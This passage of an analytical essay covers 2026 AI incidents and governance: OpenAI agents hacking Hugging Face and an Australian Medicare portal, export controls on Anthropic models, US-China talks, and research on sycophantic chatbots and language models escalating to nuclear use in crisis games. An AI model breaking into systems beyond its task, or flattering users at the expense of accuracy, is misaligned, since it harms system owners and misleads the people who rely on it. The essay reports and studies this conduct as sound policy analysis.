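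The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face's own security team stopped it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes what happened at OpenAI. Its staff contacted Hugging Face the same day, unaware that their own models were behind the attack. On 19 July they traced the attack on their own server. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it already had, and realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack, or seven from its end, to identify its own agents.

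A head of government could have done little about the attack itself. On 23 July, ten days after it ended, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (CNA, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*).

The nine days would matter much more if AI agents (systems that carry out a task by themselves) broke into a military network. Officials would have to guess who the attacker was, and a hostile state would be an obvious suspect. A leader might face demands to retaliate before the company responsible knew its agents were involved.

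The Australian government waited far longer to hear about another OpenAI agent. The agent had been researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. All the dates are Australian:

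| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 |
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 24 September | 5 |

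Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date of the breach. With Australian dates for both the breach and the email, the delay is 83 days. An early report, KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), put the breach on 18 July, but the tabled documents contradict that date.

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days of delay before Albanese's office heard about the breach, and even a healthy prime minister could not have acted in that time. The government was responsible for the other nine. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. Ministers still depended on the company to explain what had happened. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said officials had not been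 confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September.

Albanese was left to decide on the consequences of the breach. He protested to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and announced an investigation that would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. These decisions could wait a few weeks, and they called for legal advice more than technical advice. A leader probably has more influence before an incident, when he decides whether companies must report one and how quickly. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

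### Allowing or halting a model

A US cabinet officer showed in 2026 how quickly a government can cut off access to an AI model. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to two of its models. Anthropic had released one of them, Fable 5, that week, and offered the other, a more capable version called Mythos 5, to far fewer users. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

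The evidence behind the order is disputed. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), public reporting traced the order to a US company that had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards that might let users find and exploit software flaws. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic replied that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on that basis. The legal argument was also new, because Commerce had never before treated access to an AI model as an export.

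On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick partly undid the halt by exempting some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5, though not for Fable 5. A mistaken release is harder to correct, because although a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, nobody can recall one whose files people have downloaded.

The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the order the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. The order limited who could use the models, but Anthropic could still develop new ones. Halting development is a larger decision, and in 2026 companies made part of that decision themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased prototype involved and accepted slower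 research while it fixed the flaws.

### Limits agreed with a rival state

The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold talks on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". The White House said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* (UA.News) reports that they planned to compare how they test advanced models before release.

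Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, as reporting that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control". That could include what Bessent described, but it does not mention military decisions.

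No written statement from the summit included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The article quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, who wants a clear definition of which decisions must stay with people. He warned that without one, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

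An unwritten understanding depends on the two leaders' memories and on what their officials say about it. If either leader later became impaired, his aides could reinterpret it and he might not notice. Mao's contemporaries had to argue over six characters he had written for Hua Guofeng, and people outside the room in Shenzhen have no written text at all.

### Who oversees the companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

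Under the one-page accord, each company agrees to monitor its models and keep them from hacking into other systems, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the arrangement. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and the standard it must meet. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on best practices, which could later become law.

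*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord was easy for a president to make and would be easy to reverse. He could ask Congress for something stricter the following month, though a company that had spent a year building its own audit system would have reason to resist. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name members or explain what it could do. Congress could create its own body without waiting for him, though he could veto the bill.

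### Which impairment would do the most harm

Among past leaders who became impaired, some lost insight into their own condition, some came to depend on intermediaries, some had too little stamina to do the job, and some may have become overconfident. Any claim about how each of these would affect a decision about AI is an inference.

Overconfidence would probably do the most damage in the first days after a break-in, when nobody knows who is responsible and the leader has to wait while his advisers investigate. A leader who is restless and certain of his instincts may name a culprit on television and then find it humiliating to withdraw the accusation. An exhausted leader would be safer then, because engineers can contain a break-in without him. Similarly, Brezhnev's ministers kept Soviet troops out of Poland when he could barely sit through a meeting.

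Dependence on intermediaries would matter in all four decisions, since no head of government can examine a model personally, but it would matter most in deciding whether to allow one. The experts who understand a model best often work for the company that built it or for a competitor. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI commissioned two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' behaviour, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A healthy leader can ask what happened before 7 July, or bring together two experts who disagree. An impaired leader who sees only what a gatekeeper passes on may never learn that the analysis was limited to those dates. The same dependence could lead to a needless halt if the gatekeeper favoured a rival company.

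Low stamina would do the most harm in talks with a rival state. Ministers can negotiate for a leader, but they can't easily trade one ministry's interests against another's. The SALT II treaty took more than four years to finish after Brezhnev's collapse, partly for other reasons. AI companies would release several generations of models in that time, so limits written early in the talks might not suit the models available at the end. A tired leader might also sign a poor agreement just to end the meeting.

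A leader who no longer recognizes his own impairment is most dangerous when choosing overseers, because he sees no need for anyone who could overrule him. He may regard a regulator who warns him as disloyal. Wilson could dismiss Robert Lansing for holding cabinet meetings without him because Lansing served at his pleasure, and a president could remove the members of an AI committee just as easily unless Congress protected them. The damage could outlast the leader, since his successor would inherit whatever oversight he left in place.

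### Trump's guardrail remark

On 14 September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". With this post he pushed back against calls for regulation for the third time in three days, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reports that he added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* therefore interprets his position as opposition to a large increase in regulation, not as a denial that government has a role.

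The June order to Anthropic supports Trump on one point, because Lutnick used existing law to restrict a model within days of its release, faster than a new regulator would probably have managed. In his September post, Trump claimed credit for stopping Amodei. He also argued that a slowdown would help China. Vice President JD Vance also objected, finding it odd that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them. He said it felt "a little bit to me like a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. Large companies do sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

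Barack Obama and Kamala Harris, Biden's former vice president, both proposed AI measures that would outlast any one president. Obama called for concrete laws. Harris wanted new legislation, a federal oversight body, a slowdown and an international agreement that included China.

Illness is the strongest reason to rely on institutions rather than on the president alone, whichever party holds the office. A strong and smart president may not stay that way. Wilson had a doctorate and had run a university, but he still had a stroke. Trump's physician declared him fully fit in May 2026, and the argument holds whether or not that was right. If the president is the only safeguard, there is none when illness impairs the president's judgment, and the 25th Amendment offers no quick way to replace a president who insists that he is well.

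This argument leaves open how much regulation is wise. Someone could agree with Trump that the government needs no new powers over AI companies and still want a second official to sign the most serious orders. An institution can also be slow or careless. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that Services Australia had set up to receive such warnings. A regulator staffed by former AI executives might be no more independent than the accord's auditors.

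*Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, a newsletter article from Thinkable Review, proposes relying on liability. If the bosses of AI companies risk ruin when their systems hack somebody, politicians don't have to decide how to make the systems safe. Liability would also reduce the harm an impaired leader could do, because courts would apply the law without him. But it applies only after the damage is done, and a president who appoints and dismisses the attorney general has some influence over which companies federal prosecutors pursue. Private lawsuits would be harder for him to control.

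### How much one leader's health matters

Companies and agencies made most of the important AI decisions of 2026, which is good reason to think that one leader's health matters less for AI than for nuclear weapons. OpenAI chose to test its models with weakened safeguards, found its own agents and decided when to tell Australia. Hugging Face stopped the July attack. Lutnick signed the order to Anthropic, whether or not the president had asked him to, and the companies check themselves under the accord. If Trump or Albanese had been in hospital for two weeks that summer, these events might have gone almost the same way.

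The view is weakest on agreements with China, since Xi would expect a president to make the commitment. It also leaves out the fact that the leader chooses the officials who act without him. Lutnick could sign because a president had appointed him.

Inaction is harder to assess than a decision. Two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack, the White House had said it was monitoring the situation, and Trump had said he was looking at controls. In June the administration had announced voluntary security tests for models with advanced hacking abilities but had not published the details. In Reuters interviews that appear in The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026), the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden both called the response inadequate and blamed the president's closeness to the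 technology industry. Technology companies and their executives had donated more than $300 million to his 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. A supporter could equally defend the response as a deliberate policy of light regulation.

Nobody has produced evidence linking that response to Trump's health. But if a president were too ill to follow the subject, his administration could leave much the same public record of briefings, monitoring and voluntary tests. Wilson's cabinet and Brezhnev's secretaries could see papers waiting for an answer, but there may be no such papers about AI if the law does not require a president to decide anything about it by a certain date.

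## Leaders advised by AI systems, and who would notice an error

Edith Wilson and Mao's interpreters decided what reached a sick leader and passed on his answers. An AI system that summarises reports, answers a leader's questions and drafts his orders can do the same work. It can process every paper the ministries send, which no aide can, and it has no allies to promote. But a leader who reads only the summary can't tell what it leaves out. Politburo members could suspect Mao Yuanxin of slanting a message because they knew which faction he supported, but officials don't know in advance how an AI system's summary will be wrong. If they all use the same system, they may all miss the same fact.

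An AI system can also hide a leader's decline from his staff. A secretary who takes dictation notices when the leader repeats himself or can't explain what he wants. If he types a few words into a chatbot instead, the staff get a well-organised letter whether or not he could have written one. Researchers who analyse language for signs of dementia would be measuring the chatbot's words. The signs would be in what he typed, such as the same question three times in one afternoon, which his staff may never see.

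People also use drafts they haven't read. Bill Oliver, a member of the New Brunswick legislature in Canada, read aloud a sentence that introduced the next passage as a more natural and fluent version. According to Spider's Web's *Polityk miał wygłosić ważne przemówienie. Odczytał instrukcję od chatbota* (2026), the sentence looked like a chatbot's preface to the text he had requested. The recording attracted little interest until it spread on social media several weeks later. Carelessness is enough to explain the slip, but an impaired leader could make the same one, and the audience could not tell whether carelessness or impairment had caused it.

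### What leaders have disclosed

Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, said in August 2025 that he used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat "quite often" for a second opinion. According to Mothership's *Swedish prime minister roasted for using ChatGPT 'quite often' for 2nd opinion* (2025), he wanted to know what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. His remarks drew public criticism, which PC Gamer covered under the headline *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'*. By mid-2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France had also said that he used AI regularly but did not delegate his duties to it, according to a News.ru report on a French television interview.

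South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has disclosed the most about his use of AI. Before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. When critics objected in 2026 to his inviting the heads of two investigative agencies to cabinet meetings, he posted a reply from Google's Gemini. His office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). Na Kyung-won, an opposition legislator, said she had received a response from Gemini warning that one justification for the invitations could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of wording his question to get the answer he wanted.

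In September 2026, reporters on Air Force One asked Donald Trump about his own use of AI. "I use AI. Yes, I do," he said, but he would not say how. Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, gave more detail that November. He uses AI to prepare for negotiations and draft agreements, and asks it how a draft could better reflect Russia's position, according to Slovo i Dilo (2026), a Ukrainian outlet citing Russian state media. He didn't say which negotiations. None of these men has described an order that an AI system drafted.

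### Chatbots that agree with the user

Na's accusation concerns sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 leading AI language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. This second comparison makes the models look worse because the researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned.

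Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, whose average age was 38. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, were about 10% less willing to make amends, and trusted the chatbot more. In another experiment, the effect was just as strong when the researchers told participants that a person had written the replies.

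*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested whether a banner warning that a chatbot was sycophantic would reduce its influence. Among 2,800 people, the banner changed what they thought of the chatbot but not how far it swayed them.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people in which short conversations with flattering chatbots made political views more extreme and more certain. The conversations also strengthened people's belief that they were more intelligent than average. Participants saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A leader who already overrates his own judgment might therefore stop using a system that contradicts him, much as he would replace an adviser who did so.

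Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found much less to worry about. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting share prices, asked which way they were leaning, and let some consult a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% had predicted that it would push people further apart.

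The two results are compatible because a sycophantic chatbot can be worse than a critical one and still better than no advice. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no advice. Neither experiment compared a chatbot with a staff of human advisers, which a head of government already has, though some of them flatter him too. The participants also knew little about many of the tasks, so they could learn something new from the chatbot. A leader who consults one only after he has made up his mind may learn less.

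### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Labelling data is very different from governing, but the effect of effort probably applies to leaders too. A tired leader can sign a finished draft in a second, but correcting it requires working out what is wrong.

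Training may help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. The cadets were better than comparable members of the public at judging how far to trust the algorithm. They study military technology and decision-making, and most heads of government have had no such training. They were also young volunteers answering a survey, and no lives depended on their answers.

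Only one of these experiments tested older people's cognition directly, and it was small. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 younger adults about two versions of a moral puzzle in which killing one person would save five. ChatGPT then argued against each person's answer, and about a third of the participants reversed their judgment in each version. In the more upsetting version, which involves pushing a man off a bridge, older people with lower cognitive scores were more likely to change their answer.

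None of the participants reported a history of dementia, so the result concerns ordinary differences in ability. Because everyone read a counterargument, some may have changed their minds only because they were asked twice. The result still suggests a danger other than flattery. A confident leader may use a chatbot to confirm what he already thinks, whereas one in cognitive decline may give in to whatever argument it produces. Giving in can also be sensible if the argument is good, and the puzzle has no correct answer, so we can't tell whether participants were right to change their minds.

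### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn a model produced a public signal and an action, which could differ from the signal. Tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or something worse featured in 86% of Claude Sonnet 4's games, 79% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 64% of GPT-5.2's. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

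A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a time limit and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the time limit may not be the only cause, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios. Every game also had a winner and put no real lives at risk, and the models may have escalated partly because they were playing to win.

Governments are more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it take the leader's place. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists, in more than 9,500 variations, and asked for a recommendation five times each. In escalation scenarios, the models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but they recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. The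 average was 31% when the state receiving advice was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies.

The answers were also unstable. All five matched in only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% some answers chose a nuclear option and others did not. An aide could exploit this by asking until he got the answer he wanted. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five for a given question. The chance that at least one of five attempts produces that answer is

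1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67, or about 67%.

A leader with a failing memory could mislead himself in the same way, by asking again and not noticing that the answers conflict.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show that the models are worse than a president's advisers, who also disagree with one another. The multiple-choice format left out steps such as asking for more information. In a smaller test that allowed "none of the above", the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Both crisis studies tested model versions that companies keep replacing, so the percentages will go out of date sooner than the finding that a single answer is a poor guide to what a model will recommend.

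### The human-control pledge

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was political and included no means of checking compliance. Jensen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said something similar. The unwritten understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit covers military decisions more broadly.

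The pledge keeps a machine from giving the order, but not from summarising the warning, ranking the options and drafting the order for a person to approve. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review had gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. Even under that wording, the human could accept the machine's summary without checking it.

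The pledge also does not require the human to be capable of deciding, so a president who is drunk or has had a stroke can still satisfy it. Under the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, commanders screen those who handle nuclear weapons and can suspend someone for heavy drinking or taking a sedating medicine, but the president needs no such clearance. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

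Adding a test to the pledge would be difficult because someone would have to judge the leader, and neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other do it. Each country could instead promise that a second person must confirm any first use of nuclear weapons. That promise would not depend on a diagnosis, though it would still be hard to verify.

### Ali Bongo's New Year video

AI can also affect how a leader appears to the public, and people may suspect it was used when it wasn't. Ali Bongo, president of Gabon since 2009, fell ill at a conference in Riyadh on 24 October 2018. His spokesman blamed severe fatigue. The presidency later mentioned bleeding, and in December the vice president said Bongo had had a stroke. By then Gabon's Constitutional Court had altered the constitution so that the vice president could chair a cabinet meeting.

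At New Year the presidency released a short address that Bongo had recorded in Morocco, where he was recovering. His face looked stiff, he rarely blinked and one arm barely moved. Bruno Ben Moubamba, an opposition politician, called the video a deepfake, meaning one fabricated or altered with AI. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers seized the state radio station. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had reinforced doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job. Loyal troops ended the coup attempt within hours and killed two of the rebels.

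According to press reports, the soldiers who attempted the coup questioned the president's health in their statement. A genuine video of a man disabled by a stroke would have given them the same reason to act, though many later accounts say a suspected deepfake caused the coup attempt. Years of secrecy about the president's family and two months of vague bulletins had also made people more ready to believe the worst.

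Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, said in 2019 that something about the video looked wrong but that he could not be certain. Tests that *The Washington Post* reported the following year found no sign of manipulation, and medical specialists thought a stroke could explain Bongo's appearance. Tests can miss a good forgery, but a stroke is the simpler explanation and fits everything that people found strange. The government had hidden a serious illness, as the doubters suspected, but probably not by faking the video. Bongo came home in 2019 and stayed in office until soldiers overthrew him in August 2023.

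A government today could use AI video to hide a leader's stiff face. Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana, whom the Albanian authorities arrested in a corruption case, has used an AI avatar to keep addressing residents, as Slovo i Dilo also reports. Anyone who knows he is in custody can tell that the avatar is not him, but the staff of a hospitalised president could release such a video without disclosing that it was made with AI. A short public appearance before independent reporters would then be better evidence of the president's condition than any recording.

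### The autopen

The dispute over Biden's autopen concerns a simpler kind of substitution. In 2005 the US Justice Department concluded that a president may have a subordinate put his signature on a bill, for instance by autopen, but must decide to sign it himself. Barack Obama signed a bill this way in 2011 while in France. An autopen signature therefore shows only that someone operated the machine, so other evidence is needed to show that the president made the decision.

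Biden told *The New York Times* in July 2025 that he had made all the clemency decisions of his last weeks in office. For large groups of prisoners, he had approved the criteria, not every name. The paper reported that the official in charge of the autopen relied on other aides' emails recording his oral decisions. Such records did not satisfy the Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, and the committee's Democrats disputed the Republicans' report.

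In November 2025 Trump declared that he was cancelling every document Biden had signed by autopen. He could revoke Biden's executive orders however they were signed, but most legal scholars doubt that a president can undo a predecessor's pardon. The emails support Biden's account, but they are weaker evidence because some of the aides who wrote them had not heard him decide. Neither the emails nor a handwritten signature would show how well he understood each case.

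An AI system can write an order and a memo giving convincing reasons for it, whereas an autopen only adds the signature. The file could therefore look complete even if the leader had understood none of it.

### Who would notice

When an order passes through several officials, each has a chance to object. If each has an even chance of spotting a serious mistake, and they judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5^4, or about 6%, with four officials and 50% with one. If AI drafting reduces four officials to one, the order moves faster, but the mistake is eight times as likely to get through. Keeping all four helps much less if they read the same AI summary, because none of them can spot a fact that it omits.

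An office that uses AI could replace some of this lost protection. Each check in the table would reveal a different problem.

| Check | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved questions, answers and drafts | Who asked for the order, in what words and how often | Anything typed on a private phone |
| A second reader with the original reports | Facts that the summary left out or changed | Mistakes in the reports themselves |
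| Asking the leader to explain the order aloud | Whether he remembers it and knows the reasons | Poor judgment that he defends fluently |
| Regular meetings between ministers and the leader, without notes | Changes in him over months | Bad days, if his staff cancel the meeting |

Asking the leader to explain his order is the check that takes the least effort and is hardest to fake. If Biden's aides had recorded his reasons in his own words, the autopen dispute would have been easier to settle. Saved copies of the questions a leader asked an AI system would be the best evidence of a slow decline because they show what he could do without help. They would also reveal his private thoughts, and a leader who knew others would read them might stop asking honest questions or use another device.

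### The case for more AI advice

AI could leave a leader better informed than human gatekeepers do if he asks it for the best argument against his own plan. None of Mao's doctors would tell him that he was dying, but an AI system has no career to protect, and a leader can consult it at any hour. Kristersson described using AI in a similar way. Na's use of Gemini also shows that an opponent with the same tool can produce the counterargument within minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a flattering chatbot moved people away from their first inclination, which also suggests that AI could help.

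Officials can also be wrong to distrust a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to them, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information.

An AI system with a record of a leader's past orders could flag new orders that contradict them before anyone acts. It could have alerted staff when Joseph Ward promised to borrow £70 million, which his own party had not expected. It would also have flagged Mao's turn against Deng Xiaoping, which Mao probably intended. Healthy leaders change their minds often, so most alerts would be false alarms, and staff who see many false alarms begin to ignore the alerts.

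An alert's usefulness also depends on who receives it. If only the leader receives it and he is unaware of his own impairment, he will dismiss it. If the vice president or the cabinet also receives it, a leader who fears losing power has good reason to switch the system off.
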